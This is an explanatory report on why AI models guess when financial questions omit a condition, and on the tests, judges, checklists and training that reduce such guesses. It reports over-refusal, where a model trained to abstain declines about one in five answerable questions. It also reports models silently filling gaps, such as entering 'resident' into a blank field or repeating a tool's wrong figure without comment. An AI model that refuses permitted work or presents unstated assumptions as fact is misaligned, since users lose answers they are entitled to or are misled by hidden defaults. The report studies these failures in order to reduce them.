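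The phrase "err knowingly" in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper is probably too strong. In failed attempts, the models answered "I don't know" at fewer of the interruptions, and with lower confidence, than in attempts that ended in a correct abstention. They seem to have detected the problem less clearly when they failed.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a model surer that a condition is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and compared models' replies to the incomplete and complete versions.

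| Model | Tokens on complete problems | Tokens on incomplete problems | Abstained on incomplete problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

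Fan and colleagues report that reasoning models often identified the missing premise early but kept returning to the question and guessing what the user meant. Given only "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2. But o1 also wrote more than twice as much on incomplete problems as on complete ones, and it abstained the most, so long replies don't always mean that a model will guess. All of these models are now old.

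Dai and colleagues noticed something similar in Fin-R1, which often identified the missing condition in its reasoning, then continued for another 200 to 300 tokens about situations the question didn't suggest. Whether this does harm depends on what those tokens contain. Calculating the charge under each depreciation method would be useful, but choosing one method and reporting only its figure would base the answer on an unstated assumption, even though the model had identified the gap. Dai and colleagues don't report how often either happened.

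*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) separately measures how often models detect missing information and how often they abstain from answering. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both rates, but the models still detected missing information more often than they abstained because of it.

Some evidence from research agents suggests, by contrast, that models often don't notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that every agent most often proceeded without acknowledging that the request lacked information. However, the study classified agents by what they wrote, so an agent that noticed the gap without mentioning it would count as unaware. In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't acknowledge the gap, perhaps because large gaps are easier to notice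 and reduce quality more.

It seems likely that models could have identified some of the gaps they silently fill with a default, if asked. The share is unknown, and the only evidence here from finance is the remark about Fin-R1.

### Finding out why a model guesses

A tester can distinguish between several of these explanations without access to the model's internals. Each test below uses both the incomplete question and its complete version, and starts in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence the results.

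1. Ask separately whether the question can be answered. "What else, if anything, would you need to know to give a single figure?" is better than "What is missing?", which implies that something is. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes asking a model several times, finding the gap that its replies agree on and then verifying it, because a direct judgement of whether the information is sufficient can fail on questions that need inference.

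2. Supply the condition. State straight-line depreciation in one version and double-declining-balance in another. The second matters more, because a model that always assumes straight-line will get the first one right without reading the method.

3. Vary the terminology. Replace "depreciation" with "the fall in the machine's recorded value" and "residual value" with "what the company expects to sell it for". Also reword the question while keeping the technical terms, since any rewording can change a reply.

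4. Change the language. Have a second person translate the question back, to catch differences such as the Chinese "include". Then run the test with the governing standard named in both languages and again with it left out.

| Test | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Ask separately | Names the method only when it is missing | The model can recognise the gap but doesn't act on it when answering |
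| | Names nothing | It doesn't recognise the gap, or treats straight-line as too obvious to mention |
| | Asks for more on the complete question too | General caution, not recognition |
| Supply the condition | 18,000, then 40,000 | The calculation is sound, and an earlier 18,000 came from a default |
| | 18,000 both times | The model ignores a stated condition, which is a worse fault than filling a gap |
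| | Some other figure | The model lacks the rule or can't do the arithmetic |
| Vary the terminology | Flags the gap more often in plain language only | Supports the terminology hypothesis |
| | Changes as much when the technical terms stay | The model is sensitive to wording in general |
| Change the language | Answers differ until the standard is named | Each language suggests a different default |
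| | Answers differ even on the complete question | A language or translation problem, not a missing condition |

A tester can combine the tests on the audit question. If GPT-5.1-mini still answers BC in English and ABCD in Chinese when both versions name ISA 240, the missing standard didn't cause the difference. The tester could then ask which measures are required in every case. If both answers become BC, the word "should" was the likely cause.

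Ten runs per version would show how stable the replies to one question are. One question is not enough to attribute errors to a language or a set of terms, and twenty or more would be a reasonable start. The model, settings and provider should stay the same throughout, because Xu found that error rates can depend on which service runs the model.

Some developers also let users see how much probability a model gave to alternative answers, but this is a poor way to tell whether the model detected a missing condition. When Xu examined gpt-oss-120b, "conflicting" was not among the twenty most likely words for the verdict in any of the 57 cases where the model had wrongly picked a side. The model had written its reasons first, so the choice was already made by then. RealFin's format also puts the reason before the answer, so a near-certain "C" at the end of a reply doesn't show that the model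 never detected the missing duration.

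## Reducing guesses without asking too much

An investor who lives outside India asks how much money will reach their bank account if they sell a debt fund today. The holding is worth 552,835 rupees, but the fund house has to withhold tax because the investor is a non-resident. The question doesn't mention residency, but the investor's profile records it. In a case like this, the easiest way to prevent a guess is to make the assistant look up the missing fact without asking the user anything.

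### Requiring the decisive fact

Yadav and colleagues tested this in their third experiment with two questions about selling a fund. Each answer depended on one fact in the investor's records, and the models had tools to look up the investor's profile, holdings, fund prices and fund details. The researchers chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 because both had failed in exploratory runs, so the results show what fixes the problem but not how common it is.

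In the first case, the non-resident had put 500,000 rupees into HDFC Corporate Bond in January 2025 and gained 52,835. The fund house withholds 30% of the gain, plus a levy of 4% of that tax:

52,835 × 0.30 × 1.04 ≈ 16,484.5

552,835 − 16,484.5 ≈ 536,350

An assistant that misses the investor's residency answers 552,835, which is about 16,484 rupees too much.

In the second case, an investor living in India had gained 266,118 rupees on a share fund. The first 125,000 rupees of such gains each year are tax-free, but this investor had already used 60,000 of that allowance on other sales.

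| What the assistant does | Working | Tax (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the current rule and counts the earlier gains | (266,118 − 65,000) × 12.5% × 1.04 | 26,145 |
| Misses the earlier gains | (266,118 − 125,000) × 12.5% × 1.04 | 18,345 |
| Counts them but applies the rule from before July 2024 | (266,118 − 40,000) × 10% × 1.04 | 23,516 |

Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up the decisive fact in 2 of 10 runs. Mentioning the fact in a tool's description didn't help, and the model looked it up in 1 of 10 runs. When the fact was a required input to a tool, or a one-line checklist required it, the model looked it up in 10 of 10 runs and answered both cases correctly every time. When the requirement named unrelated facts instead, the model opened the profile but got the non-resident case right in at most one of five runs, so someone has to work out in advance which facts matter.

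Looking up the missing fact wasn't always enough. In one set of 15 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the investor was a non-resident, but its calculation tool had no input for residency. In 14 of them, the model still gave the tool's figure for a resident. When the researchers deleted residency from the profile, it gave the resident's figure in all 20 runs without mentioning that residency was missing. Where a form required residency, it entered "resident". A required field can therefore hide an assumption unless the value comes directly from the records.

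With a checklist, GPT-4.1 looked up the missing fact in all 10 runs but still got every answer wrong. For the share fund, it applied the old tax rule. Adding the current rule to the prompt corrected this in 5 of 5 runs, compared with 0 of 5 when the prompt gave only the facts. When a tool calculated the tax under the old rule, the model repeated the wrong figure in all 5 runs.

In the non-resident case, GPT-4.1 could state the 30% rate when asked, but it kept quoting the amount before tax. It subtracted the tax only when the question explicitly asked for the amount after tax, and even then it left out the 4% levy in six of ten runs. Customers won't always word their questions that way, so for a model like this the tax calculation should be done in ordinary program code.

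Two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, looked up the fact without being required to and answered both cases correctly in all 20 runs. With only ten runs each, though, either model's true failure rate on these cases could be as high as 28%. One extra lookup adds little work, so the requirement seems worth keeping in case a later model version does worse.

### Checking the data against the question

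A required fact doesn't help when the records themselves are unclear, as with the field called "growth" that held a change in total assets. For such cases, Yadav and colleagues wrote a prompt that has the model write out what information is needed and what each field measures before it answers. They tried it on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

| 53 answers from one ambiguous record | Without the check | With the check |
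|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 38 | 9 |
| Asked the user a question | 1 | 33 |
| Plainly correct | 11 | 0 |

The check prevented most of the wrong answers, mainly by having the model ask a question instead, but it also prevented all 11 of the plainly correct answers. Whether it is worth using depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with the inconvenience of being asked a question.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a question costs c. If the user's reply always leads to the right answer, the total costs over the 53 cases are

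no check: 38 + c

check: 9 + 33c

always ask: 53c

| Cost of a question (c) | No check | Check | Always ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 38.25 | 17.25 | 13.25 | Always ask |
| 0.75 | 38.75 | 33.75 | 39.75 | Check |
| 1 | 39 | 42 | 53 | No check |

The check gives the lowest total penalty when c is between about 0.45 and 0.91. Below that range it is better to ask every time, and above it the penalty for asking exceeds the penalty for the errors that asking prevents. This calculation penalises every question, including useful ones. Yadav and colleagues penalised only needless questions and added an equal number of cases with clearly labelled data, and found a similar range of 0.5 to about 1.

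The range depends on how often the data are ambiguous. When every figure had a clear label, the check made no real difference to wrong answers (8 without it, 9 with it), but the model still asked a question in 21 of 53 cases. If only one record in ten is ambiguous, and the model asks almost nothing about clear records without the check, then in 53 typical cases it would give about 11 wrong answers without the check, and 9 wrong answers plus 22 questions with it. Avoiding two errors justifies 22 questions only if c is below about 0.09, and at those values always asking is better still. The check is therefore never the best of the three policies when the data are mostly clear.

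A better check would let the model answer when the data match the question. Yadav and colleagues recommend this but haven't tested it. A firm that owns its data can also rename the ambiguous fields, which requires no extra work from the user.

Nobody has measured c for a real financial assistant. It is probably very small for the non-resident investor, because one question takes less than a minute and the error is 16,484 rupees. It would be much higher for someone who wants a rough figure for a fund's return and has already answered two questions.

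### Whether the model asks the right question

A clarifying question only helps if it asks for the missing condition. *QuestBench* tests whether models can do this by giving them problems that lack exactly one fact and asking them to pick the most useful question from a list. The tests ran from June 2024 to March 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the differences between types of problem are still informative.

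| Type of problem | Best score without examples or a step-by-step prompt (%) |
|---|---|
| School mathematics, written as equations | 98.0 |
| School mathematics, in words | 91.3 |
| Logic, with many connected rules | 49.9 |
| Planning how to move blocks | 47.3 |

The mathematics problems had three or four variables on average, while the logic problems had about 38. The machine question resembles the mathematics problems, since it has few inputs and only the method is missing. A tax question that depends on residency, holding periods, exemptions and earlier gains is closer to the logic problems.

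A model that could solve a problem could still choose the wrong question to ask when a condition was missing. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve at least one complete version of every logic problem, but it picked the right question for only 37.4% of the incomplete ones. The ability to detect that something was missing was also only weakly correlated with the ability to identify what it was (0.09 to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

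Giving models a way to decline didn't solve the problem either. On a mix of complete and incomplete planning problems, "not sure" was the right reply about 42% of the time. Without step-by-step prompting, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave that reply less than 5% of the time.

A simple search program did far better than any of the models on the hard problems. It followed the rules back from the goal to a depth of ten steps, and found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems. The program needs formally written rules, which most financial questions don't have. Tax questions often have them, because firms already have to program the rules to calculate the tax. For those questions, the program can work out which input is missing, and the language model only has to word the question.

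### Checking the answer afterwards

Many firms use a second model, called a judge, to check an assistant's replies before users see them. Yadav and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from their experiment with ambiguous records. Of these, 96 were wrong and 61 were acceptable. Forty-four of the wrong answers mislabelled a figure, for example by calling a change in assets "net inflow".

The judge always saw the question and the answer. In some versions, it also saw the data, a dictionary defining each field, or a note of what the user meant.

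| What else the judge saw | False labels caught (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's meaning | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| User's meaning and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| User's meaning, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| Data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| Data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Showing the judge the data made it pass more wrong answers, probably because it could find the quoted figure there. The dictionary fixed most of the false labels. A smaller judge, gpt-oss-20b, also improved but caught only 24 of the 44 even with the dictionary.

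The last row is the most realistic, because a judge in daily use doesn't know what the user meant. With the dictionary but not the user's meaning, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 42 of 52 answers that chose one interpretation of a vague question without saying so. Its instructions were to check whether the answer dealt with the question as asked, and a lump-sum return answers "what has my fund returned?". A judge should instead fail any reply that doesn't state its interpretation when others are possible. This seems a simple change, but no one has tested it.

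In the last row, the judge also rejected 28% of acceptable answers, so a firm that blocked every rejected reply would withhold a lot of good ones. It would lose fewer good answers if it sent rejected replies back to the assistant for a clearer label.

Simpler automatic checks can miss the problem. A program that only checked whether each quoted percentage appeared in the data passed 31 of 35 misleading answers about monthly investments.

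### Comparing answers from several angles

If a model answers differently when it approaches the same question from different angles, the question may be missing a condition. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called aspect-based causal abstention, which needs no retraining. In the paper's example, several models asked "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" reply "Quasimodo", the character in Victor Hugo's novel, but name real people when told to consider written records.

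1. One copy of the model proposes up to five angles, or aspects. A second copy removes unsuitable ones, and together they give each a weight.
2. For each aspect, the model writes two lines of reasoning and samples four answers. A statistical estimate based on the probabilities of those answers indicates how far to trust the aspect. Multiplying it by the weight gives the aspect's influence, α.
3. A separate program turns the main answer from each aspect into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the angle θ between that vector and the weighted average of them all.
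4. The overall disagreement is Σαθ / Σα. Above 0.5 radians, the model abstains and explains the conflict. If the average answer is close to phrases such as "I don't know", it abstains for lack of knowledge. Otherwise it combines the answers.

With GPT-4.1, the method raised the rate of correct abstentions from 47.6% to 96.4% on the unanswerable questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In the underspecified-context category, the closest to a missing condition, the rate rose only from 27.6% to 34.6%. That category seems to consist of fact-checking claims with missing or conflicting evidence, so it is still quite different from a financial question that omits the depreciation method.

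The method would probably work poorly on the machine question. A model might well give two different charges when it approaches the question from the angles of financial reporting and tax, which is the disagreement the method is meant to detect. But "the charge is 18,000" and "the charge is 40,000" differ by only one number, so a program that compares general meaning may rate them as similar. For finance, comparing the figures directly would make more sense, using the same tolerance used to decide whether a condition is material.

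The method uses about 25 model requests per question, and its thresholds involve the usual trade-off between abstaining when a question can't be answered and answering correctly when it can. On a sample of 200 questions, moving from the standard thresholds to the strictest raised correct abstentions from 44% to 88% but cut correct answers to answerable questions from 52% to 40%. Nguyen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 71.5% for the standard setting, but half the questions were answerable, so it should be 48%, the average of 52% and 44%. Because of this discrepancy, the direction of the trade-off is more believable than its size.

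### Training a model to name what is missing

Changing the model itself takes the most work. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small general model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to say "I don't know" and then explain what is missing. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3. They then used reinforcement learning on the mathematics problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, with about 30% of them unanswerable.

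| Reply | Reward on an answerable question | Reward on an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

Every reply in the required format also earns one point, which doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining. Another small model checks whether an explanation matches the reference.

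Suppose the model gives probability q to a question being unanswerable. It would solve the question with probability a if it were answerable, and explain the gap correctly with probability g if it weren't. Abstaining earns more on average than answering when

q(0.3 + 0.7g) − (1 − q) > (1 − q)a

With a = 0.6 and g = 0.8, the model should abstain when q exceeds 0.65. If it cannot identify what is missing (g = 0), the threshold rises to 0.84, so the reward discourages vague refusals. Without the penalty for needless refusals, the 0.65 threshold would fall to 0.41.

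The table shows the results on their own test, together with some of the comparisons they ran. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right on answerable questions | Needless refusals | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
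| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.9 | 11.5 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with five examples in the prompt | 70.8 | 15.0 | 66.2 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 58.4 | 50.1 |

Abstain-R1 named the missing information more often than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 8 points higher than the starting model's, so Liang and colleagues say that the training preserved performance on them. But the same training without unanswerable questions produced 67.5% accuracy with almost no needless refusals. Learning to abstain therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made the model refuse one in five questions that it could have attempted.

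The gains were also much smaller on unfamiliar tests. Abstention rose by 59 points on the test that Liang and colleagues built from the same collections as the worked examples, but by 10 and 9 points on two benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on.

Prompting came surprisingly close to training. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named what was missing, to 60.1%. Its accuracy fell by about 1 point and its needless refusals rose by 3.5 points. Adding examples takes an afternoon, so it is worth trying before any training.

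The only results from a company's own product come from online retail. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, describe an assistant at Shopify, which runs software for online shops. A large general model receives each request from a shop owner and passes it to a smaller specialised model. The researchers trained the specialised models to return a reason when they can't proceed:

- the request is ambiguous
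- it lacks an input
- the model doesn't support the task
- the request should have gone to a different model

The general model can then ask the user or redirect the request. The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%, according to an automatic judge that agreed with experts 88% of the time. Only 476 of the 4,000 test requests called for abstention, so some of the gain may have come from better answers to the other requests.

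The design would suit a bank that wants to keep a specialised model for calculations. The specialised model would return "depreciation method missing" instead of 18,000, and the general model would then either look up the accounting policy or ask the user.

No one has published a similar test with a financial model. In RealFin, Dai and colleagues propose a two-stage training method but didn't try it.

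### A decision procedure for a financial assistant

The procedure below starts with the measures that need fewer resources. Some steps are based on small experiments and others haven't been tested, so a firm should measure the effect of each on its own questions.

First, for each common type of question, a specialist lists every condition that could change the answer by more than the reporting tolerance and notes where to find its value.

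| Missing condition | Where to find it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Investor's tax residency | Customer records | Pass it to the tax calculation automatically, and stop if it is blank |
| Current tax rule | A dated list that the firm maintains | Calculate the tax in code |
| Gains made through another firm | Only the investor knows | Ask, because the possible amounts are too many to list |
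| Direct or Regular plan | Holdings, if the user owns the fund | Use the plan held, or else give both figures with labels |
| Depreciation method | The company's accounting policy | Use the policy, or else give a figure for each plausible method |
| Meaning of a data field | Whoever supplies the data | Correct the label, and until then say what is unclear |

**2. The system should require the facts that the records contain.** The model shouldn't be able to enter its own value. If a field is blank, the model should ask a question or give two labelled answers instead of filling in "resident".

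**3. The assistant should state the alternatives when there are only a few.** If it knows which product the user holds, it should give the figure for that product first. Otherwise, it should follow an order fixed in advance that doesn't favour the product that earns the seller more commission.

**4. The assistant should ask when listing won't work.** Listing won't work when there are too many possible figures or the assistant has nothing to calculate from. If the alternative is to rely on one default, a question is worth asking when the chance that the default is wrong exceeds c. In the earlier example, 70% of users mean straight-line depreciation, so that default is wrong 30% of the time, and the assistant should ask if a question is less than 0.3 times as bad as a wrong answer. It should ask about one condition at a time, starting with the one that changes the answer most.

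**5. Examples in the prompt come first, then a judge.** The examples should include both incomplete and complete questions, to show when to ask and when not to. The judge needs a definition of every data field and an instruction to fail answers that rely on an unstated interpretation.

**6. Measurement before release.** The paired test described earlier gives the main figures. The tester should also run three tests that follow from the experiments with Indian funds: blank out a required fact, give the assistant an outdated tax rule, and count how many questions it asks when the data are clear.

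Rare failures need many runs to detect. If a model makes no errors in n independent runs, the upper limit on its true error rate, at 95% confidence, is about

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

Ten clean runs leave a limit of 28%, as with the newer models in the tax cases. Getting the limit below 5% takes 73 clean runs, and below 1% takes 381. The runs should cover different customers and products, because repeating one question shows only how the model handles that question. The firm should repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

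**7. Comparing a specialised model under the same conditions.** The firm should apply steps 1 to 5 to every candidate, since required facts and calculations in code may remove most of the difference between them. The comparison should include the strongest general-purpose model the firm can use and the model the specialised one was built from.

A specialised model is worth choosing if it guesses less often than a general-purpose one on the firm's own incomplete questions, without asking for clarification more often on complete ones. A higher score on financial exams isn't enough reason to choose it. A specialised model could also be the better choice if it does equally well and costs less, or if the firm has to keep customer data on its own computers.
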